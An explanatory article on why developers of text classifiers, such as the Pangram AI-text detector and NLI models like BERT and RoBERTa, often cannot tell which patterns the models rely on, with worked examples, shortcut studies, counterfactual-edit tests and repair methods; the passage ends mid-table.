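# Why the developers of a text classifier may not know what patterns it relies on

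## What developers know and do not know about a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, websites use them to find abusive comments, and teachers and publishers have recently begun using them to judge whether a person or a language model wrote an essay. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers usually collect correctly labeled texts and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels as closely as they can.

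Developers who build a classifier this way can measure how often it is right, to several decimal places if they have enough test texts, but they may have no idea which patterns affect its score. A pattern here is any property of a text that a classifier could respond to, such as a word, a format, a style or a way of arguing. This gap in knowledge does not exist for the simplest classifiers, which make it easier to see where the gap comes from.

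### From a text to a label

A modern classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. It then combines the vectors into a score. According to an older page on the website of Pangram, a company that sells a detector of AI-written text, its product uses a neural network to turn the token vectors into one output vector. A last component, the classifier head, converts that vector into a 0 for human or a 1 for AI. *Vanguard*, a detector built on the language model ModernBERT-large, outputs the probability that a machine wrote the text and by default flags any text that scores above 0.5.

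The developer chooses the threshold. A higher threshold catches fewer machine-written texts but also wrongly flags fewer human-written ones. The usual measure of these wrong flags is the false positive rate, the share of texts without the property that a classifier flags as having it. When the property is rare, even a rate that sounds tolerable can make most of a detector's flags wrong. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives one competitor's false positive rate as 9.24 percent. If that detector checked 10,000 documents, 500 of them machine-written, it would wrongly flag about 878 human-written documents, more than the total number of machine-written ones.

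Developers estimate these rates on examples that they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on such examples when they come from the same source as the training data. High held-out accuracy means that the classifier has found patterns that predict the label in that source, but developers can't tell from the accuracy alone what those patterns are.

### A filter that anyone can read

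Take a spam filter that looks for two words. It starts from a bias of −1.0, adds 2.5 if the message contains "free", and subtracts 1.0 if the message contains "meeting". The sum, z, becomes a probability of spam through the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Only four cases can arise:

| The message contains | z | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| "free" only | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "meeting" only | −2.0 | 0.12 |
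| both words | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The filter flags the message that has both words if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

A classifier relies on a pattern if changing only that pattern changes its score. Deleting "free" from the message with both words lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.12, so this filter relies on "free". Developers can learn this without running the experiment, because a weight of 2.5 multiplies the odds of spam by e^2.5, about 12, whatever else the message contains. The weights also give a complete list of the patterns the filter relies on. It does not respond to capital letters, the sender's name or the length of the message, because it has no weight for any of them.

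The developer of this filter can read its weights, but some of them may still be bad. Suppose that all the ordinary mail in the training data came from one office, where people often write "meeting". The word then predicts "not spam" in that data, though it is not part of what "not spam" means. Such a pattern is called a shortcut. Held-out mail from the same office would not expose the problem, since the word predicts the label there too. A spammer who added "meeting" to every message would expose it quickly. The developer can find it before then by looking at the word's weight, and she can set that weight to zero.

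### Why visible weights are not enough

The weights become harder to interpret if the filter also has an internal unit that switches on only when both "free" and "meeting" occur, and then subtracts 3.0 from the sum. A message with both words now has z = −2.5 and a spam probability of about 0.08. The weight on "free" is still 2.5, and adding "free" to a message with neither word still raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.82, but adding it to a message that contains "meeting" now lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.08. Whether "free" counts for or against spam depends on the rest of the text, and someone reading the weights has to follow the whole calculation to find out.

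The calculation for one such unit can be done by hand. A language model has a vast number of units, arranged in layers, and most no longer correspond to a word. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of other tokens. By the last layers, the vector for "free" depends on the passage around it. In Pangram 3.3.2, a version from spring 2026, each vector has 5,120 entries, according to *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026), and the network has at least 40 layers.

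Developers can have full access to a text classifier's weights and still not know which patterns it relies on. Pangram has put one of its detectors online for download, and Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* describes it as a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta with about three billion weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. A researcher can inspect every weight and still be unable to say how replacing a semicolon with a dash would change the score without testing it. Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty because much of what the detector computes comes from the earlier, general training, which Meta carried out on data that Pangram did not choose.

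Pangram is ordinary in this respect. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". The page is advocacy, but Gao's remark fairly describes the problem a developer faces after fine-tuning a detector.

### What Pangram's developers know

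Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), the company has many customers in publishing and a new partnership with the newsletter platform Substack. Pangram is a useful example because its staff have written and spoken at some length about their detector, including what they cannot explain about it.

The developers know their data well. For the 2024 version, Emi and Spero started from a pool of about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that hardly any machine-written text would be mislabeled as human. Spero described the other half of the data on the *Complex Systems* podcast, in the episode *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*. For each human text, Pangram asks a language model for a counterpart, such as a five-star review of the same restaurant or an essay on *Moby-Dick*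 in the style of a ninth grader. The classifier then trains on the pairs.

The pairing gives the developers some control over which patterns the classifier learns without requiring them to look inside the network. If both halves of the data discuss the same restaurants at the same length, a classifier gains little from relying on topic or length. Emi and Spero similarly removed emojis from their test set and standardized its quotation marks and spacing, so that no detector could score well by relying on formatting. Their conclusion that the test measures detection "based on content" is too strong, because a classifier could still respond to sentence length, word choice, paragraph structure and many other features.

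The paired texts also differ systematically in date, because the human texts are from 2021 or earlier and their machine-written counterparts come from later models. In *How does Pangram work?*, the company's explanation for general readers, Aerts (2026) admits that Pangram will have to adjust as the language changes and calls the problem a research priority. The composition of the data cannot show whether dated vocabulary affects Pangram's score.

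The developers know the architecture too. According to Pangram (2026), version 3.1 of the program takes texts of at least 75 words, splits them into windows, and gives each window a score between 0.0 and 1.0 and one of four labels, from "Human-Written" to "AI-Generated". Masrour and colleagues write that the flagship detector is a fine-tuned language model with no hand-made features. Several earlier detectors depended on perplexity, a measure of how improbable each next word is according to a language model, but this detector does not use it.

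That choice left the company without a kind of explanation that users of perplexity have. Perplexity detectors notoriously label the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, and Aerts can explain exactly why. The Declaration appeared thousands of times in language models' training data, so each next word is highly predictable to them, and the detectors classify predictable text as AI-written. Anyone who knows that the detectors rely on this one feature can trace the mistake to it and could have predicted the same trouble with the Bible. Pangram's approach avoids this mistake, but its developers can't trace the remaining mistakes to a known feature in the same way.

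Developers know the training objective, which is a penalty for wrong scores. The standard penalty for one text is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the message that has both words, the original spam filter's penalty is 0.47 if the message is spam and 0.97 if it is not. Training lowers the average penalty. The formula has no term for the patterns a classifier relies on, so two classifiers that rely on quite different patterns can have the same average penalty.

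Developers can correct a classifier's errors without knowing what caused them. Emi and Spero found that training stalled early, and they suspected that most examples were too easy to teach the network anything more. So they ran the half-trained classifier over a large pool of human texts, picked out those it wrongly flagged, generated a machine-written counterpart for each, and trained again on the enlarged set. They call this hard negative mining. When they kept all email out of training, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the messages in a public archive of emails from the Enron corporation. After they trained on most of that archive, it made no errors on 1,000 messages that they had set aside. The added training corrected whatever it was about email that had misled the classifier, at least for Enron's email.

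Finally, developers have measured their classifier's error rates. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent for Pangram 4, the successor to Pangram 3.

They do not have a list of the patterns that change the score and how much each one changes it, which the two-word filter does provide. In an interview with AI Policy Perspectives, Spero called the classifier a black box and said that the company does not have "a ton of interpretability" into why it makes its predictions. The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away* summarises the interview. Masrour (2026) also calls networks of this kind black boxes in *Pangram Space*. He and his colleagues have begun to study the detector's internal numbers, and they describe their findings as early.

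### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion about classifiers comes from running together three claims about a pattern.

- **Association:** the pattern goes with the label in the data. Counting is enough to establish this, and nobody needs a classifier to do it.
- **Reliance:** the classifier's score depends on the pattern. To establish this, someone has to change the pattern, hold the rest of the text fixed, and compare the scores.
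- **Mechanism:** a known internal computation produces that dependence. This takes a mechanistic account, a description of the internal steps by which the model turns a text into a score.

Even a simple spam filter may not rely on a word that is associated with spam in its training data. Suppose "winner" occurs only in spam, and always alongside "free". Training may then leave "winner" with a weight of zero, because "free" is enough to identify those messages. A person who counted words would report "winner" as a perfect sign of spam, but the filter would not respond to it. A classifier can also respond to a pattern that never occurred in its training data, such as a run of symbols from an unfamiliar alphabet.

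Pangram's "AI Phrases" feature shows customers which phrases in their text are more frequent in AI writing. Masrour and colleagues state that the detector does not directly use these phrases as features. The score may well still depend on some of their words, because the network processes every word in the text. But the list comes from counting, so it shows only that the phrases are associated with AI writing, and a customer who takes it as the reason for the verdict has misunderstood it.

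People who experiment with a detector from outside can usually learn what its verdicts rely on, but not the mechanism. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram scored a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written and the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as entirely human, both with high confidence. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, he could get human verdicts on those. One writer's account of his own texts is little evidence of how often such reversals occur, but it does show that the verdict on a passage can depend on the text around it. The windows may plausibly be responsible, because cutting or embedding a passage changes which sentences the program scores together. DeBoer had no means of checking this, and the windows would explain only why the input differed, not why the network scored one input as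 human and the other as AI.

The developers' statements also mix claims about association with claims about reliance. Spero told AI Policy Perspectives that language models' arguments on a given topic cluster in a narrow band, while human arguments vary widely. This is a plausible association. The Decoder's article makes a claim about reliance when it reports that the detector picks up on structural patterns in how a language model organises a document. It adds that even Pangram does not fully understand those patterns, and it describes no test in which someone changed a text's structure and kept everything else the same.

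On the podcast, Spero argued that Pangram relies on something subtle. He finds it hard to tell whether a formulaic letter is AI-written but is confident that Pangram can, so he concludes that there is "almost certainly something deeper" at work than em dashes and the word "delve". If the detector is accurate on such letters, he is right that it uses more than the obvious tells. But the deeper pattern could be either a lasting trait of machine writing or a shortcut in Pangram's data, because both would produce the same accuracy on similar letters.

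Aerts makes the bolder claim that visible mannerisms are one signal "among hundreds of thousands" and that no single aspect of a text decides the result. A network of this size has room for that many signals, but given what Spero says about interpretability, it is hard to see how anyone could have counted them. Even a correct count would not justify reassuring writers who like em dashes, because one pattern can be enough to change the result for a text near the threshold. In the two-word filter, no single word fixes the score either, yet deleting one word lowers a message's score from 0.62 to 0.12.

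### Where the missing knowledge matters

One reason to care how a classifier works, even if it is right nearly all the time, is that its error rate describes the texts on which the developers measured it, and the next texts may differ. Researchers call text from a source, topic or period unlike that of the training data out-of-distribution text. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, summarises earlier research on AI-text detectors as finding that they perform well on familiar text and less well on out-of-distribution text, and takes this as a sign that they rely on peculiarities of their datasets.

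*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test of Pangram's detector on 100 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and versions of each rewritten by several language models. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labeled 66 percent of that model's abstracts fully human, though it made no mistakes on the human ones. In May, after the release of Pangram 3.3.2, the detector did much better, presumably because the company had added the new model's writing to its training data. The test covers one kind of text, and the detector improved within months. But according to Aerts, the company generally expects new models to inherit much of their predecessors' style and therefore remain detectable, and that expectation was wrong for GPT-5.4's abstracts. A developer with a list of the patterns the detector relied on could have checked the new model's writing for them on the day of release,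 instead of having to run the detector and count its mistakes.

A classifier can also make more errors on one group's writing than on another's. Emi and Spero recount that earlier detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native speakers of English far too often, perhaps because of their simple language. If that explanation is right, the detectors relied on a pattern associated with both machine writing and the writing of one group of people. Emi and Spero found no false positives when they tested their own classifier on 91 essays from an English-language exam and on 3,907 essays by school pupils who were learning English. The larger test is stronger evidence, since zero errors in 91 essays is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. Developers can run such tests without knowing which patterns a classifier relies on, but the results apply only to the groups tested. To identify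 other groups at risk, such as people who write from templates or who learned to write from legal documents, developers need some idea of what the classifier responds to.

People affected by a classifier's decision sometimes want a reason for it. Lenders in the United States have faced this problem with credit models, and Laura Blattner of Stanford GSB points out that a lender who cannot explain how it evaluates applicants may break fair lending rules. No such rules cover accusations of using AI, although Pangram acknowledges in its documentation for version 3.3 that false accusations can damage reputations and cause emotional trauma. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished in an interview with Lawfare between an explanation, which people want to make sense but which need not be causally correct, and interpretability, which aims at what is mechanistically correct.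 A list of suspicious phrases shown to the accused is an explanation in Batson's sense, so it can look like a reason without identifying what caused the classifier's decision.

DeBoer began his experiments after a reader accused him of using AI and cited Pangram's verdict on the 300-word section. If the two-word filter had flagged him, he could have pointed to the word "free" and argued that honest people use it. He knew he had written the section himself, but Pangram's verdict came with no reason he could dispute, so he paid for a licence and ran the whole essay through the same detector.

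## Patterns in the training data, and tests of whether a model uses them

Developers who can't interpret a classifier's weights can look for patterns in its training data and test whether the classifier responds to them. Researchers have done a lot of this work on natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" is neutral, because the speaker may eat dairy for some other reason.

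That pair comes from MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). They took the premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. For each premise, an online worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time.

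### Guessing the label from the second sentence alone

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than that, because without a premise there is nothing for "the pets are sitting on a couch" to follow from or contradict. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier, a simple one that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label for 53.9 percent of the MNLI test pairs from the same genres as the training data. On SNLI, an older dataset that workers wrote in the same way from photo captions, it reached 67.0 percent.

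Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got similar results with a neural network and extended the test to ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. A program had generated another of the six from existing annotations, so human writers are not the only source of the problem. On that dataset the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system, which was given both sentences, scored 80.6.

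The workers' habits explain many of the patterns in SNLI and MNLI. People who have to invent three sentences for every premise soon find quick ways to do it. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a plausible detail, such as a purpose or a reason, which made "because" and adjectives like "sad" signs of neutrality. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones or deleted some words. These habits also made sentence length a sign of the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with a combined total of at least 12 words and punctuation marks are neutral.

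Some of the workers' habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions describe dogs.

Nobody could have found these shortcuts by checking examples one at a time, since the workers' labels were mostly right. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is in the distribution of the examples, not in any single one. It is also hard to remove. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left only in neutral and entailed pairs, and a model can learn to treat it as a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

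### Whether models with both sentences ignore the first

Hypothesis-only classifiers show that the data contain shortcuts. They leave open whether a classifier that receives both sentences relies on them.

Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6 percent on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. A model that had learned only the same shortcuts as the hypothesis-only classifier would get almost every hard pair wrong, so a model that scored 64 percent was also using much other information. Some of the hard pairs may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the artifacts.

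A better test changes the premise, or context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took pairs that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the context so that a different label became correct, leaving the suspicious words in the hypothesis in place. A model that relied on those words alone would have kept its old answer, but models given both the context and the hypothesis could still use the context to override the words. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets but reports that some models do fall back on part of the input, depending on the task and the data, so developers have to run the test on their own classifier.

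### Word overlap and the HANS test

Hypothesis-only models can't detect shortcuts that involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were using one such shortcut, predicting that a premise implies any sentence made out of its own words. Training on MNLI does little to discourage this, because 2,158 pairs in the training set support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

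They built a test set called HANS, in which this assumption and two narrower versions of it give the right answer half the time. It contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. One of the models they tested was BERT, a Google language model that scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test after they fine-tuned it on MNLI.

| Assumption: the premise implies | A pair where it fails | BERT's accuracy where it holds | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
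|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in the last column. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got every pair wrong. The sentences are somewhat unnatural, and online workers scored only 76 percent on a sample of them. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the assumption held, while almost all of BERT's errors came when it did not hold.

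This is good but indirect evidence that BERT relied on word overlap, because McCoy and colleagues compared different sentence pairs and did not vary the overlap within a pair. Their claim that the behaviour is consistent with the assumption is about right. Their result also describes particular trained models, and training runs that differ only in their random starting point can score quite differently on HANS.

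When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100 percent and its MNLI score hardly changed. They then repeated the training without some of the templates. In one run, none of the passive premises left in the added data implied their hypotheses. BERT then rejected every valid passive inference in the test, such as the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

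### How UNMASK finds candidate patterns

NLI research up to this point depended on people guessing what the shortcut might be. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the guessing and then tested each guess on trained models. Their method has one stage for finding patterns associated with labels in the training data and a separate stage for testing whether a model relies on them.

The method starts with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" and "mustn't". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description and sends faulty rules back for rewriting. The 625 proposals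 yielded 172 distinct working rules.

The next stage is counting. For each rule and each label, the program fills in a table with two rows and two columns. Scaled to 1,000 contradictions and 2,000 other pairs, the published figures for the negation rule come to roughly this:

| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,720 |

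The odds of finding a negation word are 316 to 684 among contradictions and 280 to 1,720 among the other pairs. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.84, or 2.86 in the paper, where rounding has not interfered. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. (The paper's introduction attributes the 2.86 to the word "never" alone, but its detailed results make clear that the figure belongs to the whole list.)

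Fisher's exact test then gives the probability, or p-value, of a table at least this lopsided if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, so about 26 could pass at the usual 5 percent level by chance even if no rule were related to any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and discards everything after it. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the remaining results to about 5 percent.

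Each surviving association must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in the 30 percent of the pairs that the program had set aside. After removing near-duplicates, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring rules. These include the negation rule, three measures of word overlap, and a rule for hypotheses more than 1.5 times as long as their premises. Researchers had previously found several of these shortcuts by hand.

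### Editing a pattern out of the text

Everything so far concerns the dataset. To test a model, UNMASK uses counterfactual edits, small changes that remove a pattern from a text and leave its correct label as it was. (Srikanth and Rudinger made the opposite kind of edit, which leaves the pattern in place and changes the label.)

GPT-4o writes the edit. The rule's own code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with an account of what went wrong. The measurement is then simple. For each accepted edit, the program computes

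Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair),

where the label is the one that the pattern goes with in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average probability falls by more than 3 points and a paired t-test, which compares the average change with its variation across pairs, makes chance an unlikely explanation (p below 0.01).

They ran the test on BERT and on RoBERTa, a model of nearly the same design that had more extensive general training. They fine-tuned each on MNLI three times, with different random seeds, and the verdicts agreed across all three. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten are enough to show the range:

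| Pattern | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average change in the label's probability | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | yes | yes |
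| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 points | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | no | no |

The changes in probability are presumably BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT relied on.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, but it would be safer to say that nobody knows whether BERT relies on it. The test had only 27 pairs, and by Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The measured fall of 7.4 points is also larger than the falls for some patterns that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless take the failure as proof that a strong association need not lead to reliance.

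The results for RoBERTa are better evidence for the same conclusion. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the same data as BERT and tested with the same edits, yet three contradiction patterns that changed BERT's score had little or no effect on RoBERTa's. The clearest example is a pattern that combines words like "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, which has an odds ratio of 5.39. Removing it lowered BERT's contradiction probability by nearly 7 points but made almost no difference to RoBERTa's. A developer who knew everything about the MNLI data could not have predicted this difference from the data alone, because the two models had learned different things before they were trained on MNLI.

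### What an edit changes besides the pattern

The results depend on edits that remove a pattern and nothing else, which is difficult to achieve in ordinary language.

In one of the published examples, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal contains "neither" and "no one". The edited version says that temples "cannot" take the pagoda form because the style "is unknown". The code accepts this edit because "cannot" is not among the 21 words on its list, even though it is a negation. If BERT relies on negation in general, this edit removes only part of that pattern. The edit also removes three other patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that when patterns occur together, the measured change is an upper bound on what each contributes.

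The 15-point fall for word overlap is hard to interpret for a different reason. The rule counts every shared word, including "the" and "was", so an editor often has to rewrite most of a sentence to get below the limit. Part of the fall could come from the new wording being rarer or the inference being harder to follow.

Edits can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label, but only 45 of the 50 NLI edits had. One of the other five, for example, had softened "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned an entailment into a neutral pair, the entailment probability from a perfect classifier would fall by up to 10 points on average, even though it used no shortcut. That is worryingly close to the size of the effects in the table. The true distortion is probably smaller, because the five cases were borderline,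 and it does not explain why the same edits changed BERT's output but not RoBERTa's.

Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. UNMASK found ten lists of words for each of two datasets, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test 13 of the 20 lists, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average change was 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this is the correct result, because words like "terrible" are part of what makes a review negative and are therefore not shortcuts.

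This can't be the whole explanation, because the test measures reliance and a classifier can rely on a legitimate word. A more likely reason is that the edited review had to remain negative. If "terrible" is removed and the rest of the review is still scathing, the remaining text can support the same score. The reviews in one dataset average 231 tokens, which leaves plenty of other evidence. The null result therefore means that the classifier does not need the words on that list when the rest of the review points the same way. The result also comes from a single training run of one model.

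### Using the patterns to repair a classifier

If the patterns confirmed by UNMASK cause errors, training a model to depend on them less should make it more accurate where they mislead. The best repair for BERT's NLI errors was a form of product-of-experts training. A small model learns to predict the label from the patterns alone. During training, its prediction is combined with the main model's, so the combined prediction improves very little if the main model learns the same patterns. The method also works with a hypothesis-only model as the small one, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a recent version.

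With this training, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41 to 64.99 percent, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. For comparison, always answering "entailment" would score 50 percent on HANS. The retrained BERT was still right only 19 percent of the time when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise but did not follow from it. RoBERTa started at 74.48 percent on HANS and gained about 4 points.

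Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Classifiers trained on such comments can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, and outside testers have found this fault in deployed systems too. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups of comments. Each group combines one of eight identities, such as Muslim or LGBTQ, with a label of toxic or non-toxic.

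UNMASK had no identity labels to work with, but six of its ten rules turned out to contain identity terms, and between them they covered six of the eight identities. It missed "male" and "female". Removing the patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by between 24 and 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to assemble equal-sized groups of comments and retrained only the last layer of each classifier on them:

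| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy before repair | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Worst-group accuracy after repair | 71.84% | 72.12% |

An earlier study used the same kind of repair with hand-labelled groups and reached 70.1 percent, so the automatic rules seem to be an adequate substitute. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.59 to 90.99 percent.

The rule with the largest effect on CivilComments was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". This is hard to call a shortcut, since insults are a large part of what "toxic" means. UNMASK can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should rely on it.

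### Newer detectors and reward models

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the versions in these experiments have little more than 100 million weights, compared with about three billion in the detector that Pangram put online. Better models do not necessarily rely on fewer shortcuts. RoBERTa does far better than BERT on HANS, but before repair it had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT on CivilComments.

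*Exploring the Interpretability of AI-Generated Response Detection with Probing* (Choi and Zu, 2025) also offers little evidence that size solves the problem. Choi and Zu fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish essays by people taking an English test from essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. They added artificial typing errors to the machine-written essays so that the detector could not rely on clean spelling. The detector scored 99.1 percent on held-out essays.

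They then counted words and found, for example, that "additionally" appeared about 19 times as often in the machine-written essays as in the human ones. They picked 149 words that were typical of one group and had a synonym typical of the other, and replaced them with those synonyms throughout the test essays, changing about 12 words per essay. The detector's accuracy fell to 58.0 percent, and it identified only 209 of the 1,194 machine-written essays.

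Nearly all of this came from 100 words typical of machine writing. When Choi and Zu swapped only the other 49, which were typical of human writing, accuracy stayed at 96.6 percent. One of the 49 was "people", which was twice as common in human essays, but replacing such words with words like "individuals" did not make the detector label human essays as machine-written. Both sets of words were associated with a label in the training data, but the detector responded strongly only to the words typical of machine writing. Because Choi and Zu swapped all 100 of those words together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most, or how much of the effect came from the human-sounding words that replaced them.

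Choi and Zu repeated the test with three other models, two of them larger versions. The large version of DeBERTa, a newer model, had the best result of the four on held-out essays, with one mistake in 2,349. After the swaps it had the worst result, labeling 1,097 of the 1,194 machine-written essays as human-written. Even the larger models are small by current standards, and Choi and Zu trained them on essays from a narrow source, so the result may not apply to Pangram's detector, which would need its own test.

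Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to preference data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that its developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, so it can pick up shortcuts much as an NLI classifier can. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the counting stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of such preferences, and found that apologetic words were associated with the preferred answer in the safety questions, with an odds ratio of 25.5. In another part of the collection, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected. They did not test any reward model, so these results show only associations in the data.

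*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that does test the models. It takes 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and generates possible reasons for the model's preference in each pair. It keeps a reason as a potential bias only if the model disagreed with the human judgement on that pair and the reason passed counterfactual tests in both directions. This avoids accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. However, the method will miss a bias that happens to favour the answer humans preferred in all 50 pairs.

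Editing one property at a time is no easier for chatbot answers than for NLI pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses edited answers as training data, notes that changing a relevant quality of an answer may inadvertently change irrelevant ones too. To counter this, it matches two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the pair a tie. If a reward model has learned to favor bullet points, these ties train it not to reward them in answers that don't address the question.

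All these tests begin with a list of candidate patterns, and a classifier may rely on one that nobody has listed. UNMASK requires each pattern to be written as a line of code, which works for word lists and lengths but excludes topic, style and most of what a reader would call meaning. It tested 95 candidates on one part of RewardBench2 and found no association. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether that part has no superficial patterns or only ones that their rules can't express. Spero suggests that language models' arguments cluster in a narrow range, which would be hard to write as a line of code. If Pangram's detector relies on that pattern, UNMASK would probably miss it.

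## What can be proved about classifiers and word-importance scores

To use UNMASK or the hand-made tests before it, developers must first guess which pattern matters. They could avoid guessing if high accuracy guaranteed that a classifier relied on the right patterns, or if a program could find the patterns by scoring every word in a text for importance. Researchers have proved several results about these two possibilities, and most are discouraging.

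### Two patterns that always occur together

Suppose the training data for a spam filter contain two patterns, a and b, each either present (1) or absent (0), and every message with one also has the other. The correct score is 2 for messages with both patterns and 0 for messages with neither. At least three formulas get every training message exactly right:

| Formula | Score with neither | Score with both | Score with only a |
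|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
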